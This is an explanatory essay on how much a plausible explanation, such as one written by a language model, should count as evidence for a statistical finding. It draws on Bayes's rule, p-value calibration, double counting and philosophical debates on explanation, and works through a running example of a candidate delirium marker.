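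Many published predictors also fail the stricter checks. Liu and colleagues took their basic rules from Hou and colleagues (2020), who retested 452 published predictors, leaving out the smallest companies and giving larger ones more weight. They found that 65% failed, or 82% after a correction for multiple testing. Chen and colleagues instead used a collection whose statistics mostly match the original papers. A pattern confined to tiny companies can pass under one set of rules and fail under the other, so the share of published predictors that are "spurious" depends partly on which companies a finding is supposed to apply to. Seventeen of the agent's 38 independent signals weakened significantly over time, much as the published ones had.

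### Simulated genomes and star signs

In finance, returns can fade even when the original finding was true, so a fade doesn't show that the finding was false. Two studies from other fields avoid this problem because the researchers in each had good reason to consider any finding false.

Geneticists scan genomes for regions that natural selection has recently shaped, then look up what the genes in those regions do. If the functions fit together, for example if several of the genes help an animal cope with cold, researchers often treat this as a sign that the scan has worked. Pavlidis, Jensen and colleagues (2012) tested this practice in *A Critical Assessment of Storytelling* by simulating evolution without selection, so that every region the scan picked out was a false positive. They found that the scans could have a very high false positive rate, and that they could still build a reasonable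 biological story around the regions.

Their study shows that false positives can have a coherent story, but not how often they would, or whether genes under real selection would have a better one. GPT-4 declined to name most random gene lists, which suggests that a careful reader can sometimes tell a real pattern from a chance one. Still, a coherent story is weak support for a scan, because false positives can have one too. A researcher who keeps looking through gene functions until some of them fit is also picking from the results a second time.

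Austin, Mamdani and colleagues (2006) tested links between star signs and illness, which hardly anyone would believe. In *Testing multiple statistical hypotheses resulted in spurious associations*, they randomly split the 10.7 million adult residents of Ontario in half. In the first half, they searched 223 common reasons for hospital admission until they had two for each star sign that were significantly more frequent among people born under it. When they tested these 24 associations in the second half, only two were significant again. People born under Leo had more gastrointestinal bleeding (p = 0.045), and those born under Sagittarius had more fractures of the upper arm (p = 0.012).

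With 24 tests and no real effects, one would expect $24 \times 0.05 = 1.2$ false positives, so two is unremarkable, and neither result stayed significant after a correction for the number of tests. Testing on held-back data eliminated 22 of the 24 associations without anyone having to judge whether astrology was plausible. A theory could easily have made one of the other two, the fracture result, seem credible. People born under Sagittarius have birthdays in late November and December, and a language model could write a plausible paragraph about sunlight during pregnancy, vitamin D and bone strength. Described as an effect of birth season, the result would look like an ordinary medical finding that had already passed one replication.

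### Theories that make sharper predictions

Theory has a much better record in some other sciences. Varma, who trained as a particle physicist, gives the example of the Higgs boson, which physicists predicted decades before anyone detected it. They used the theory to work out what to look for when there was still no result to explain. In finance, a theory typically predicts only that some group of companies should earn more than another, and researchers can often find a different theory for the opposite result. The most detailed models do produce exact numbers, but their builders chose the settings to match existing data.

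Chen and colleagues prove that predictors with a theory will decay less than mined ones if, among predictors with equally good past returns, those with a theory have higher and more stable true returns. At least one of these two conditions evidently failed for the risk theories in finance. The proof doesn't rule out both conditions holding in physics, or in a branch of medicine where researchers understand the mechanism well enough to predict the size and timing of an effect.

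The mechanism proposed for marker 7 is closer to the finance theories. Inflammation before surgery would make delirium more likely, but the mechanism doesn't specify by how much.

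## How much should a plausible explanation change the probability that a finding is true?

A plausible explanation should make a finding more probable only to the extent that true findings get one more often than false findings do. If a language model can plausibly explain 95% of true findings and 90% of false ones, its explanation should raise the probability that a finding is true from 28% to about 29%. A reader who takes the same explanation for strong evidence might raise it to 66%. These figures come from Bayes's rule, the theorem for updating probabilities in light of evidence.

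### Bayes's rule in odds form

The rule is easiest to use with odds. A claim that is 10% likely has odds of 1 to 9, or one chance of being true for every nine of being false. The *posterior odds* (the odds after new evidence) are the *prior odds* (the odds before it) multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Evidence with a ratio of 1 doesn't change the odds. Evidence is *diagnostic* if its ratio clearly differs from 1.

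The marker 7 team has two pieces of possible evidence, the data and the rationale. Let H be the claim that marker 7 is associated with delirium in patients like theirs, D the data, and R the fact that the model produced a plausible rationale. Then

$$\frac{P(H \mid D,R)}{P(\neg H \mid D,R)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(D \mid H)}{P(D \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(R \mid D,H)}{P(R \mid D,\neg H)}$$

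The last fraction is the likelihood ratio of the rationale. It is conditional on the data because the team told the model the result before it wrote its reply. Even a detailed, elegant and biologically correct rationale counts as evidence only if the model would have been less likely to produce one as good for a false finding.

### How much is p = 0.03 worth?

Suppose first that the team had chosen marker 7 in advance, tested nothing else, and thought it 10% likely to be associated with delirium. The p-value can't be used directly in the formula, because it is calculated assuming there is no effect. The likelihood ratio also requires the probability of such data if there is an effect, which depends on the effect's unknown size. Sellke, Bayarri and Berger (2001), in *Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses*, avoid this problem by calculating the largest ratio a p-value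 can reasonably support.

With no effect, all p-values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, so their probability density is 1 everywhere. With a real effect, small p-values are more common. Sellke and colleagues describe this with the density $\xi p^{\xi-1}$, where $\xi$ lies between 0 and 1 and lower values put more of the probability near zero. The likelihood ratio in favour of an effect is therefore $\xi p^{\xi-1}$ as well. It is largest when $\xi = -1/\ln p$, and substituting that value gives

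$$\text{largest likelihood ratio} = \frac{1}{-e\,p \ln p}$$

The formula holds for p-values below $1/e$, or about 0.37. Above that, the largest ratio is 1, so the data can't favour an effect. The table applies the formula to a claim that was 10% likely beforehand.

| p-value | Largest likelihood ratio | Highest probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.5 | 21% |
| 0.03 | 3.5 | 28% |
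| 0.01 | 8.0 | 47% |
| 0.005 | 13.9 | 61% |
| 0.001 | 53 | 86% |

The ratios are small because real effects don't often produce p-values just under 0.05 either. A weak effect produces them about as often as no effect does, and a strong one usually produces much smaller p-values. Sellke and colleagues calculate that a p-value between 0.04 and 0.05 is at most 3.7 times as likely with a real effect as with none, whatever the effect's size. This limit is somewhat higher than the one their formula gives, because the formula doesn't allow the effect to be exactly the size that best fits the data. Allowing that, which they consider too generous, could raise the ratio for p = 0.03 to about 5.3 and the probability to 37%.

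The 28% is therefore close to a best case. Sellke and colleagues say their formula is biased against the null hypothesis. They also describe simulated trials of many drugs, half of which do nothing. Among the drugs with a p-value near 0.05, at least 23% do nothing, and typically close to 50%. In *Three Recommendations for Improving the Use of p-Values*, Berger and Benjamin (2019) for this reason suggest calling a new discovery with p between 0.005 and 0.05 "suggestive" instead of "significant".

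The 10% starting probability is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. If the team had good reason to think there was a 50% chance that marker 7 is associated with delirium, the same p-value could raise that probability to at most 78%.

### How much is the rationale worth?

If a model produces a plausible rationale for 95% of true findings and 90% of false ones, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Such a rationale raises the probability that the marker 7 finding is true from 28% to 29%.

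The two rates are illustrative and come from *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026), which uses them for pictures that an image generator reconstructs from people's brain activity. Such a picture can look realistic even when the brain signal contributed almost nothing, because the generator fills in the rest. If genuine reconstructions look realistic 95% of the time and spurious ones 90%, realism is almost worthless as evidence. But suppose the judge has to use the reconstruction to identify which of 100 pictures the person saw. If genuine reconstructions succeed 90% of the time and spurious ones 1%, a success has a likelihood ratio of 90.

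A rationale can also help distinguish true findings from false ones. In Hu and colleagues' test on gene lists, a confident name from GPT-4 had a likelihood ratio of at least 7 (0.96/0.13). For findings like marker 7, nobody has measured how often a model gives a confident rationale when the finding is true and how often it does so when the finding is false.

If the model can plausibly explain 95% of true findings and 90% of false ones, the team would learn more from a failure than from an explanation. Failure is twice as likely for a false finding (10%) as for a true one (5%), so it would halve the odds that the finding is true and lower the probability from 28% to 16%.

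Suppose a reader decides that the rationale multiplies the odds of the claim about marker 7 by five, an invented figure. The probability then rises from 28% to 66%. That would be right only if the model gave plausible rationales for at most 20% of false findings. As a rough comparison, if the confidence ratings in Tešić and Hahn's first experiment were probabilities, an explanation multiplied the volunteers' odds by about 1.6, which would take marker 7 from 28% to 39%.

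### Twenty markers

The team did not in fact choose marker 7 in advance, and 20 independent, useless markers have a 46% chance of producing at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower. The median of their smallest p-value is 0.034, so the team's best result is about what we would expect from useless markers.

Kamitani and Shirakawa describe two correct ways to allow for this. The first is to assess the claim that some marker in the group is real by averaging the likelihood ratios of all 20. Marker 7's ratio of 3.5 then gets only a twentieth of the weight, and most of the other ratios are unimpressive. The second is to keep the 3.5 but give marker 7 only its share of the group's prior probability. Both give the same posterior odds, so applying both would discount the result twice.

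Suppose the team thought there was a 10% chance that one of the 20 markers was associated with delirium, but had no idea which. Marker 7 then starts with a probability of 0.5% (odds of 1 to 199), and the data raise it to at most 1.7%. The table shows what the rationale adds, using the highest ratio that the data allow.

| Marker 7 before the study | After the data | With a rationale worth 1.06 | With a rationale treated as worth 5 |
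|---|---|---|---|
| 10% likely | 28% | 29% | 66% |
| One of 20 sharing a 10% chance | 1.7% | 1.8% | 8% |

Which row applies depends on how many real effects are expected as well as on the number of tests. If each of the 20 markers had an independent 10% chance of being real, two real ones would be expected, marker 7 would start at 10%, and the first row would apply. The mined stock-market patterns likewise held up only where there were real effects to find. Readers who hear only about marker 7 and its rationale can't tell which row applies.

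### Counting the same knowledge twice

A careful reader could arrive at the factor of five by counting background knowledge twice. Suppose marker 7 would have had prior odds of 1 to 45 if nobody knew anything about inflammation and delirium. The existing research multiplies those odds by five, to 1 to 9, which is a proper use of the research. The model then presents the same research as a rationale, the reader multiplies by five again, and the probability rises from 28% to 66%.

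Thompson (2011), in *What role should investigative facts play in the evaluation of scientific evidence?*, describes a closely related problem in forensic science and calls it the criminalist's paradox. Examiners who use everything they know to get the right answer can make the court more likely to get the wrong one. For example, an examiner who can't decide whether a smudged fingerprint matches a suspect's might report a match after hearing that the suspect has confessed to touching the object. Because confessions are usually true, the examiner is now more likely to be right. But the jury also hears about the confession, and treats the match as separate evidence even though it is partly based on the confession.

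If an examiner who knows nothing of the case wrongly declares a match once in 10,000 comparisons, and knowing about the confession raises that to once in 1,000, the match becomes weaker evidence. Its likelihood ratio falls by 90%, other things being equal. In the case of Josiah Sutton, a young Texan wrongly convicted of rape, the victim's identification and the DNA result were both wrong, but each lent support to the other. The DNA analyst knew that the victim had identified Sutton, and the victim knew of the DNA result when she identified him again in court.

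Gebharter and Sikorski (2026), in *The relevance principle from a causal perspective*, define the *double-counting fallacy* as using a piece of evidence more than once to confirm or disconfirm a hypothesis. They discuss a rule meant to prevent this, under which experts should use extra information only if it changes how probable their evidence is, given that the hypothesis is true or given that it is false. Under this rule, a fingerprint examiner could consider the surface the print came from but not another laboratory's DNA result. They show that the rule fails in some causal arrangements and propose improved versions, which they say apply to any science that relies on expert evaluation.

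The language model built the mechanism in the marker 7 paper from the p-value and the cited literature, so it isn't a third, separate piece of evidence. An immunologist who already knows the literature and has seen the result should give the mechanism a likelihood ratio very close to 1. A reader who knows no immunology can reasonably learn from it that the link is less far-fetched than it seemed, and should then adjust the prior odds once. Even that reader should remember that the literature could also have explained a low level of the marker.

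### The effect and the mechanism together

Another error is to judge "marker 7 is associated with delirium because it reflects inflammation" more probable than "marker 7 is associated with delirium". The longer claim can't be more probable, because it is true only if the shorter one is. If the association is 28% likely, and each of four steps in the mechanism is 80% likely given the association and the steps before it, the probability that the association and the whole mechanism are both real is about 11%.

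People often misjudge how much a plausible explanation should change a probability. In experiments published in 1983, Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about a Mr F., picked at random from a health survey of men. 58% of the students thought it more probable that he "has had one or more heart attacks and he is over 55 years old" than that he has had one or more heart attacks. Age helps to explain heart attacks, and this link seems to cause much of the error, because the share fell to 29% when the man over 55 was a different person, Mr G.

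Experts made the same kind of mistake. At a forecasting congress in 1982, one group of participants, most of them professional analysts, put the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14% on average. Another group estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland *and* a suspension of relations, and gave 0.47%. No one could consistently hold both estimates, because a suspension together with an invasion can't be more probable than a suspension alone. The first group may simply not have thought of Poland, though, and a reminder of a neglected cause can be useful.

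Tversky and Kahneman found that mentioning a cause or motive tends to make an event seem more probable if the cause explains the event well, is fairly likely in itself and does not come to mind straight away. A good rationale for marker 7 would meet all three conditions. Mechanisms also seem to affect these judgements more than statistical association does. In *Causal Attribution As Mechanism-Based Story Construction*, people rated combined explanations as more probable than their parts when the explanations described mechanisms, but not when they described covariation.

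Counting cases makes it easier to see that a combination can't be more likely than one of its parts. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave the combination a higher figure. When they asked for the number of men out of 100 instead, only 25% did. The marker 7 team could likewise imagine 100 findings with the same statistics. At most 28 would be real, and any whose proposed mechanism was also correct would have to be among those 28.

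### Phantom evidence

Kamitani and Shirakawa turn the problem of convincing but uninformative results into a general formula. They write T for the claim that a piece of research achieves its target (for a finding, that it is true) and C for the judgement that it is convincing. The likelihood ratio is then

$$\Lambda = \frac{P(C \mid T)}{P(C \mid \neg T)}$$

Genuine results usually look convincing, so the numerator tends to be close to 1. The ratio therefore depends mostly on the denominator, the probability that a false result looks convincing. Generative AI raises this probability because developers train models to produce text and images that people find plausible. If the denominator rises as high as the numerator, looking convincing is no longer evidence that a result is genuine. The proportion of true findings in a journal that chose papers only for being convincing would then be the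 same as the proportion among its submissions.

On this account, readers overrate a convincing result because they imagine far more possibilities than the system had. If there seem to be N possible outputs, a convincing one looks like a one-in-N success. But if a share γ of the system's outputs would look convincing even when the target is absent, the system's *effective number of options* is only $k_{\text{eff}} = 1/\gamma$. For a rationale, N might be the number of paragraphs someone could write about marker 7, most of them nonsense. If the model writes a plausible paragraph for 90% of false findings, $k_{\text{eff}}$ is about 1.1.

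Selection and leakage raise the denominator further. Let $m_{\text{eff}}$ be the number of independent analyses that the researchers effectively try. *Leakage* means that information about the right answer gets into the evaluation, for example when researchers use the same data to choose variables and to test them. Let λ be the degree of leakage, from 0 to 1, and r the probability that a leaked analysis looks convincing when the target is absent. Then approximately

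$$P(C \mid \neg T) = 1 - (1 - \gamma_\lambda)^{m_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad \gamma_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\gamma + \lambda r$$

With no leakage, 20 analyses and γ = 0.03, this gives the 46% chance of at least one result as good as marker 7's.

*Phantom evidence* is the difference between the evidence a reader perceives and the evidence there is, measured in logarithms so that separate contributions add up:

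$$\Delta = \log\big(N \cdot P(C \mid \neg T)\big) \approx \log\frac{N}{k_{\text{eff}}} + \log m_{\text{eff}} + \log\frac{\gamma_\lambda}{\gamma}$$

The first term comes from imagining too many options, the second from selection, and the third from leakage. The approximation holds only while convincing false results are rare.

Kamitani and Shirakawa give an example with a million imagined options, 50 effective ones, 20 analyses and no leakage, in which 90% of genuine results look convincing. They measure evidence in bits, each of which doubles the odds. A reader who assumes that a spurious result has a one-in-a-million chance of looking convincing divides 0.9 by that chance and gets a likelihood ratio of 900,000, or 19.8 bits. With 50 effective options, the chance is 2% and the ratio is only 45, or 5.5 bits. Trying 20 analyses raises the chance to about 33% and lowers the ratio to 2.7, or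 1.4 bits, so the reader has overestimated the evidence by about 18 bits.

The 19.8-bit figure depends entirely on the assumption of a million imagined options. With a thousand, the reader would perceive 9.8 bits, and the real evidence would still be 1.4 bits. The paper doesn't measure how many options readers have in mind or whether they reason this way, so the size of the illusion is hypothetical. The 1.4-bit figure is better supported, because researchers can use a negative control to estimate the probability of a convincing result without a real effect.

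### Why polishing adds no information

The team might ask the model for a clearer version of its rationale, with a better opening and more detail on the blood-brain barrier. If the model works only from the first version, the new one adds no evidence about marker 7. Given the first version, the model is just as likely to write any particular second version whether or not the association is real, so the rewrite has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1.

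Kamitani and Shirakawa make the same point with the *data-processing inequality*, a theorem of information theory. Information about the target enters through the primary data, passes into whatever the researchers present, and from there into the reader's judgement. If I is the amount of information that one thing carries about another, then

$$I(T; \text{data}) \geq I(T; \text{presentation}) \geq I(T; C)$$

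Each step can lose information but can't add any. Better writing may still help readers by preserving more of what the data contain. Having a language model grade the text adds no information either, unless the model can check it against independent information.

The theorem requires the presentation to depend on the target only through the primary data. A language model's rationale doesn't strictly meet that condition, because the model has also learned from other research. If it retrieves a study of marker 7 that the team had missed, the team has new evidence. The team should weigh that study by the strength of its data and count it only once. Rewriting the paragraph that cites it would again add no evidence.

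### Limits, and the objection that this is only Bayes's rule

Kamitani and Shirakawa say their argument applies best where the judgement is subjective and a convincing result is easy to produce. The argument is weaker where an independent check is easy, as with a mathematical proof that a computer can verify. The numerator also isn't always close to 1, because in fields with small studies, such as psychology and neuroscience, many real effects fail to give convincing results. A stricter test can reject true findings along with false ones.

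They also warn against using their formula to calculate an exact amount of phantom evidence. Researchers often can't say how many analyses they might have tried, and the answer depends on N and on how "target absent" is defined. For example, a rationale that is as available for false findings generated by chance as for true ones may be less available for false findings generated by a faulty blood test. In some fields, a good negative control may be impossible to construct. The formula also measures evidence, not usefulness, so a rationale with a ratio of 1 might still suggest a good experiment.

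They consider the objection that all this is just Bayes's rule. They agree that the mathematics is not new, but reply that the formula shows where generative AI creates a problem, in the probability that evidence looks convincing when the target is absent, and connects that probability to a way of measuring it. They add that significance testing has encouraged researchers to count positive results, which draws attention away from how often the same procedure would give a positive result when there is nothing to find.

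The reply is fair, but it makes the contribution modest. For marker 7, the ordinary odds calculation gives the same answer without estimating N. Either way, the team can't know how much weight to give its rationale until it knows how often the model would produce one for a marker that has no effect.

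## When does an explanation count as evidence?

An explanation supports a finding when it brings in facts that come from outside the finding and would have fitted badly with a different result. Philosophers disagree about whether the quality of an explanation adds any support beyond those facts. Medical researchers have had a similar argument about biological mechanisms since the 1960s.

### Inference to the best explanation

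A doctor who sees a fever and a spreading rash after a recent tick bite may diagnose Lyme disease because it would explain both symptoms. The philosopher Gilbert Harman named this kind of reasoning *inference to the best explanation* in 1965. He considered an explanation better if it was simpler, more plausible, less ad hoc (less obviously invented to deal with one awkward fact) and explained more (quoted in Elliott, 2021, *Inference to the best explanation and the new size elitism*). Elliott observes that philosophers who debate such virtues don't argue that simple theories would explain best if true. Much of what is called inference to the best explanation may therefore have little to do with explaining.

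Peter Lipton distinguished two meanings of "best" in "inference to the best explanation". The *likeliest* explanation is the one most probably true, and the *loveliest* is the one that would give the most understanding if it were true. Opium's "dormitive power" is a likely explanation of why it sends people to sleep, but not a lovely one. Some conspiracy theories are lovely but unlikely. If "best" meant likeliest, inference to the best explanation would only mean believing whatever is most probable. Lipton made the more interesting claim that loveliness is a guide to likeliness.

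The rationale for marker 7 is lovely because it connects an operation to a confused patient through steps that a reader can picture, but those steps also make the whole rationale less likely to be true. *Explanatory Reasoning and Informativeness* (McCain and Poston, 2024) discusses a related objection from Bas van Fraassen, that explanatory reasoning adds information to a hypothesis and adding information doesn't confirm it.

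### The screening-off argument

Roche and Sober (2013), in *Explanatoriness is evidentially irrelevant*, put the question in terms of probability. Let H be a hypothesis, O an observation, and E the statement that H would explain O if both were true. O may well make H more probable. Roche and Sober ask whether E makes it more probable still, and answer that it doesn't:

$$\Pr(H \mid O \,\&\, E) = \Pr(H \mid O)$$

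When this holds, O *screens off* E from H. Suppose researchers observe a large group of people and find that heavy smoking was much more common among those who got lung cancer after 50. If they then learn that a man outside the group got lung cancer after 50, they should think it more probable that he had smoked heavily, and they can use the data to estimate how much more probable. Being told that heavy smoking would *explain* his cancer gives them no reason to raise their estimate again.

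The statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that a gene might cause both lung cancer and a craving for cigarettes. In that case smoking wouldn't explain anyone's cancer, but the estimate for this man would stay the same because it comes from the observed frequencies. Roche and Sober don't conclude that Fisher's theory was as good as its rival. If smoking causes cancer, persuading people to stop should reduce it, whereas if a gene causes both, stopping should make no difference.

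Lipton and others have proposed that explanatory merit might instead affect how probable a hypothesis is before the evidence comes in. Roche and Sober reply that these prior probabilities mostly come from earlier evidence, to which the same argument applies. They are also sceptical about probabilities assigned before any evidence at all. The hypothesis that a man smoked heavily explains a lot if he gets lung cancer and little if he doesn't, so someone who doesn't know whether he got cancer can't say how much it explains.

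McCain and Poston objected in 2014 that one example with plenty of frequency data can't settle every case. They argued that Newton's theory gained support because it explained the planets' orbits, even though nobody had frequency data on how often theories like Newton's are true. In *Explanatoriness and evidence* (2014), Roche and Sober answer that the support came from the logical link between the theory and the orbits. They give the simpler example of a machine that makes some fair pennies and some crooked ones that land heads 95% of the time. If half the pennies are crooked (a figure added here for illustration), one head raises the probability that a penny is crooked from 50% to about 66%. Learning that crookedness would explain the head doesn't change that probability.

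McCain and Poston argue mainly that an explanation can make a belief more *resilient*, meaning less likely to change with new data. In their example, Sally and Tom draw ten imaginary "x-spheres" from an urn of a thousand and get five blue and five red. Both give the next sphere a 50% chance of being blue, but Sally also knows that x-spheres explode unless people store the two colours in equal numbers. If the next ten draws are all blue, Tom should change his estimate but Sally shouldn't. Roche and Sober agree, but say that Sally's knowledge about explosions accounts for the difference and that having an explanation adds nothing.

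In a later reply, *The Evidential Impact of Explanatory Considerations*, McCain and Poston say that knowing about the explosions *is* having the explanation. On their view the screening-off test amounts to a "prohibition against counting the same facts twice", which is good advice but doesn't make explanations irrelevant.

Roche and Sober are right about a reader who already knows all the relevant facts and has worked out what follows from them. Real readers often haven't done this, and they may learn from an explanation that a theory implies an observation, or that two things they knew about are connected. McCain and Poston are then right that the explanation changes what they should believe. An immunologist reading the marker 7 rationale is close to the first kind of reader, and a surgeon may be closer to the second. Neither should raise their confidence further because the facts fit together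 well.

Roche and Sober also allow that explanatory merit could be a sign of truth without being a reason for it. In their comparison, if people in red vests happened to give correct answers more often, a red vest would be evidence of a correct answer, but it would not be a sound basis for a theory of inference. Similarly, a good rationale can be evidence, but only while it accompanies true findings more often than false ones.

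Explanations may also matter because of what people know about similar cases. *A false dichotomy in denying explanatoriness any role in confirmation* (Lange, 2023) argues that a hypothesis can gain some credibility if it would explain a fact in the same kind of way that other facts have been found to be explained. If doctors had already traced several other forms of delirium to inflammation, an inflammatory explanation of this one would deserve more credit than an unfamiliar kind of explanation. Lange therefore rejects Roche and Sober's conclusion that there is nothing special about explanatoriness. But the credit comes from the earlier discoveries, so it belongs in the prior odds.

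### Prediction and accommodation

The rationale for marker 7 fits the result because the model knew the result when it wrote the rationale. Philosophers have long disputed whether fitting an explanation to a known result, called accommodation, supports a theory less than successfully predicting the result does. John Maynard Keynes thought in 1921 that timing by itself was irrelevant, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) recounts. In his view, people who propose a hypothesis in advance usually have some reason for it, and that reason strengthens the hypothesis, so a mere guess gains no support from being made before the result.

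Most philosophers now care less about when a theory appeared than about whether its author built it to fit the data. Astronomers knew about an oddity in Mercury's orbit well before Einstein explained it. But Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, notes that philosophers often count the oddity as a prediction of general relativity, because it seems to have played no part in constructing the theory.

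Roger White (2003) compares a theorist to an archer whose aim may be good or bad. A theorist's chosen theory may fit the data because the theorist designed it to, or because the theorist's way of choosing theories tends to hit the truth. If we know the theory was designed to fit, its success is no evidence about the theorist's aim, but if it wasn't, success is evidence that the aim is good and so that the theory is true. A model that had to name one of the twenty markers and a direction before seeing any data would match the team's result by chance one time in forty, but a model that explains the result afterwards is almost certain to fit it.

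Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, trace the weakness of accommodation to *overfitting*. Measurements contain random error, so a theory that matches them too closely has partly fitted the error, and will predict new data badly. One way to guard against this is a score devised by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike:

$$\text{score} = \log \Pr(\text{data} \mid \text{best-fitting version of the model}) - k$$

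Here k is the number of adjustable parameters in the model. An extra parameter improves the score only if it makes the data more than about 2.7 times as probable.

Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists with the same data. Penny bases her theory on part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie uses all of it to build hers. If both arrive at the same theory, or if someone can compare the scores of their theories, it doesn't matter that Penny predicted some of the data. But a reader who can't see the theories or how the scientists built them should have more confidence in Penny's, because her success suggests that she did not overfit.

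A verbal rationale also has adjustable parts, such as which patients it applies to, when the inflammation starts and whether the marker should be high or low. Nobody counts these parts, so researchers can't lower a rationale's score to account for them. Successful predictions are therefore especially useful for judging verbal rationales.

Data used to construct a claim can also support it well. Deborah Mayo gives the example of a class's average test score, which is calculated entirely from the students' scores and could hardly be better supported by them. She contrasts this with a study that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting, and found some strong correlations. For Mayo, a test is *severe* if a false claim would probably fail it. A false average would almost certainly fail the check against the scores. But a search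 through so many pairs will probably find correlations even if none of the pairs are related, and the marker 7 team's search had the same problem.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes John Worrall's view of experiments that fill in a missing detail of a theory. The wave theory of light doesn't specify the wavelength of sodium light, so physicists work it out from an experiment. That experiment supports the completed theory only if there is separate support for the idea that light is a wave. In the same way, the team's data can fill in the word "high" in the claim that high marker 7 reflects an inflammatory process leading to delirium, but they don't show that this process is occurring.

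Accommodation has one advantage over prediction. Dellsén points out that scientists who have announced a prediction have a motive to make the data agree with it, sometimes without realising. After the French physicist René Blondlot claimed in 1903 to have discovered "N-rays", which don't exist, more than 40 other French scientists reported seeing the same effect. Nobody on the marker 7 team had a reason to favour marker 7 while diagnosing delirium. That makes the measurements a little more trustworthy, but it doesn't correct for testing twenty markers.

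### Biological plausibility in medicine

In 1965, the British statistician and epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill proposed nine things to consider before deciding that an association is causal. They include its strength, whether other studies find it, whether the supposed cause comes first, and whether it is biologically plausible. Hill thought plausibility helpful but not essential, and wrote, "What is biologically plausible depends upon the biological knowledge of the day" (quoted in *Turtles all the way down*, Buis and van Roosmalen, 2021).

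*The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* (Höfler, 2005) cites a warning about the opposite problem from the statisticians David Cox and Nanny Wermuth, that a plausible explanation is often easy to give once an association has been observed. Buis and van Roosmalen add that epidemiologists have no standard method for weighing mechanisms, so they can pick whichever mechanism fits their results.

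In *Epidemiology and biological plausibility in assessing causality*, Savitz (2021) argues that an epidemiological study should not get a "validity bonus" for agreeing with biological evidence. Only bias or random error can make the study's result misleading, and a mechanism found in laboratory research removes neither. Savitz would use biology before the study, to decide what to measure and when, and again at the end, as a separate line of evidence that specialists assess on its own merits.

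The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson give mechanisms a larger role. According to the *Russo-Williamson thesis*, to establish that A causes B, one must show both that they are correlated and that a mechanism links them. *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?* (Jones, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026), which Williamson co-wrote, defends this view. The mechanism is required because a correlation alone might be spurious, and it must be able to account for the size of the correlation.

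Buis and van Roosmalen disagree with the thesis that establishing causation requires evidence of a mechanism. They argue that if two groups of people are alike in every respect except A, and random error is negligible, a difference in B shows that A causes it, whatever the mechanism. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the thesis requires only evidence that some suitable mechanism exists, not knowledge of all its details. Jones and colleagues accept that a good randomised trial can provide part of that evidence by making other explanations of the correlation less likely.

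Hill's own practice had something of both views. According to *Protocol*, a 2025 plan for a review of face mask research, Hill ran the first randomised trial of the antibiotic streptomycin for tuberculosis. The trial found a benefit, but Hill did not think this settled whether the drug was effective. He was cautious because of evidence about a mechanism, namely that bacteria could become resistant to the drug.

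### A story about a mechanism and evidence for one

The marker 7 team has a correlation but only a description of a mechanism, which isn't enough to satisfy the Russo-Williamson thesis. Jones and colleagues have in mind studies that test whether the mechanism's parts exist and do what the description says. For marker 7, such a study might measure whether patients with high levels have more active immune systems before surgery, and whether the blood-brain barrier leaks before they become confused.

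Miriam Solomon, whom Jones and colleagues quote, warns that accounts of mechanisms give an illusion of completeness, even though other mechanisms may interfere at any step. Jeremy Howick lists treatments that doctors adopted because of reasoning about mechanisms but that proved useless or harmful, including bloodletting and putting babies to sleep on their stomachs.

Howick's list also includes drugs for irregular heartbeats, which show that evidence for the parts of a mechanism may not be enough. Irregular beats after a heart attack are a sign of danger, and researchers had confirmed that the drugs suppressed them. But in a large trial, patients who took the drugs died at a higher rate, because other effects of the drugs outweighed this one. The thesis does not support such treatments, because it requires both a mechanism and a correlation with the outcome that matters, which here was survival.

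### Precognition and handwashing

Some theories have enough support to outweigh a significant result that contradicts them. In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments that appeared to show people responding to random future events. In one, students seemed to recall words better if they practised them *after* the memory test. Few scientists were persuaded. According to a writer quoted in *Why Most Research Findings About Psi Are False*, the controversy instead made people distrust psychology's methods, because Bem had used the field's ordinary procedures and statistics.

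This reaction was reasonable. Physics and everyday experience both support the principle that causes come before their effects, and it has survived far more tests than nine experiments could provide. Critics of Bem's result had a well-tested theory that ruled it out, which is a stronger objection than being unable to think of a mechanism.

Later experiments supported the doubts about Bem's results. *Failing the Future* (Ritchie, Wiseman and French, 2012) repeated the memory experiment three times with 150 people in total and found no evidence of the effect (p = 0.83). In another of Bem's experiments, people guessed where a picture would appear before a computer chose its position, and were right 53.07% of the time, where chance would give 50%. *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science* (2023) reported a replication in several laboratories, designed together with supporters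 of Bem's hypothesis, in which people were right 49.89% of the time. Bem has not conceded, and *Feeling the future* (Bem, Tressoldi and colleagues, 2016) combined 90 experiments and reported a small effect with a p-value of about one in ten billion. Such a p-value makes chance a poor explanation, but it doesn't rule out selective reporting or flawed experiments, which remain far more plausible than information travelling back in time.

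Savitz discusses a similar dispute over studies that linked power lines to cancer. Some physical scientists said the studies had to be wrong because they contradicted established findings. Savitz replies that if the studies were wrong, they must have contained a flaw. That is true, but a strong theory can still be good evidence that such a flaw exists.

Critics can also reject a true result because it conflicts with what they believe. *Explanations and Causal Judgments Are Differentially Sensitive to Covariation and Mechanism Information* reports that in nineteenth-century Vienna, about 10% of the women who gave birth in one of a hospital's clinics died of childbed fever, compared with under 4% in the other. Ignaz Semmelweis noticed that students in the deadlier clinic dissected corpses before attending the women. When the students moved to the other clinic, so did the high death rate, and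 handwashing greatly reduced deaths. Leading obstetricians refused to believe Semmelweis, and Buis and van Roosmalen say most of them took another fifty years to change their minds.

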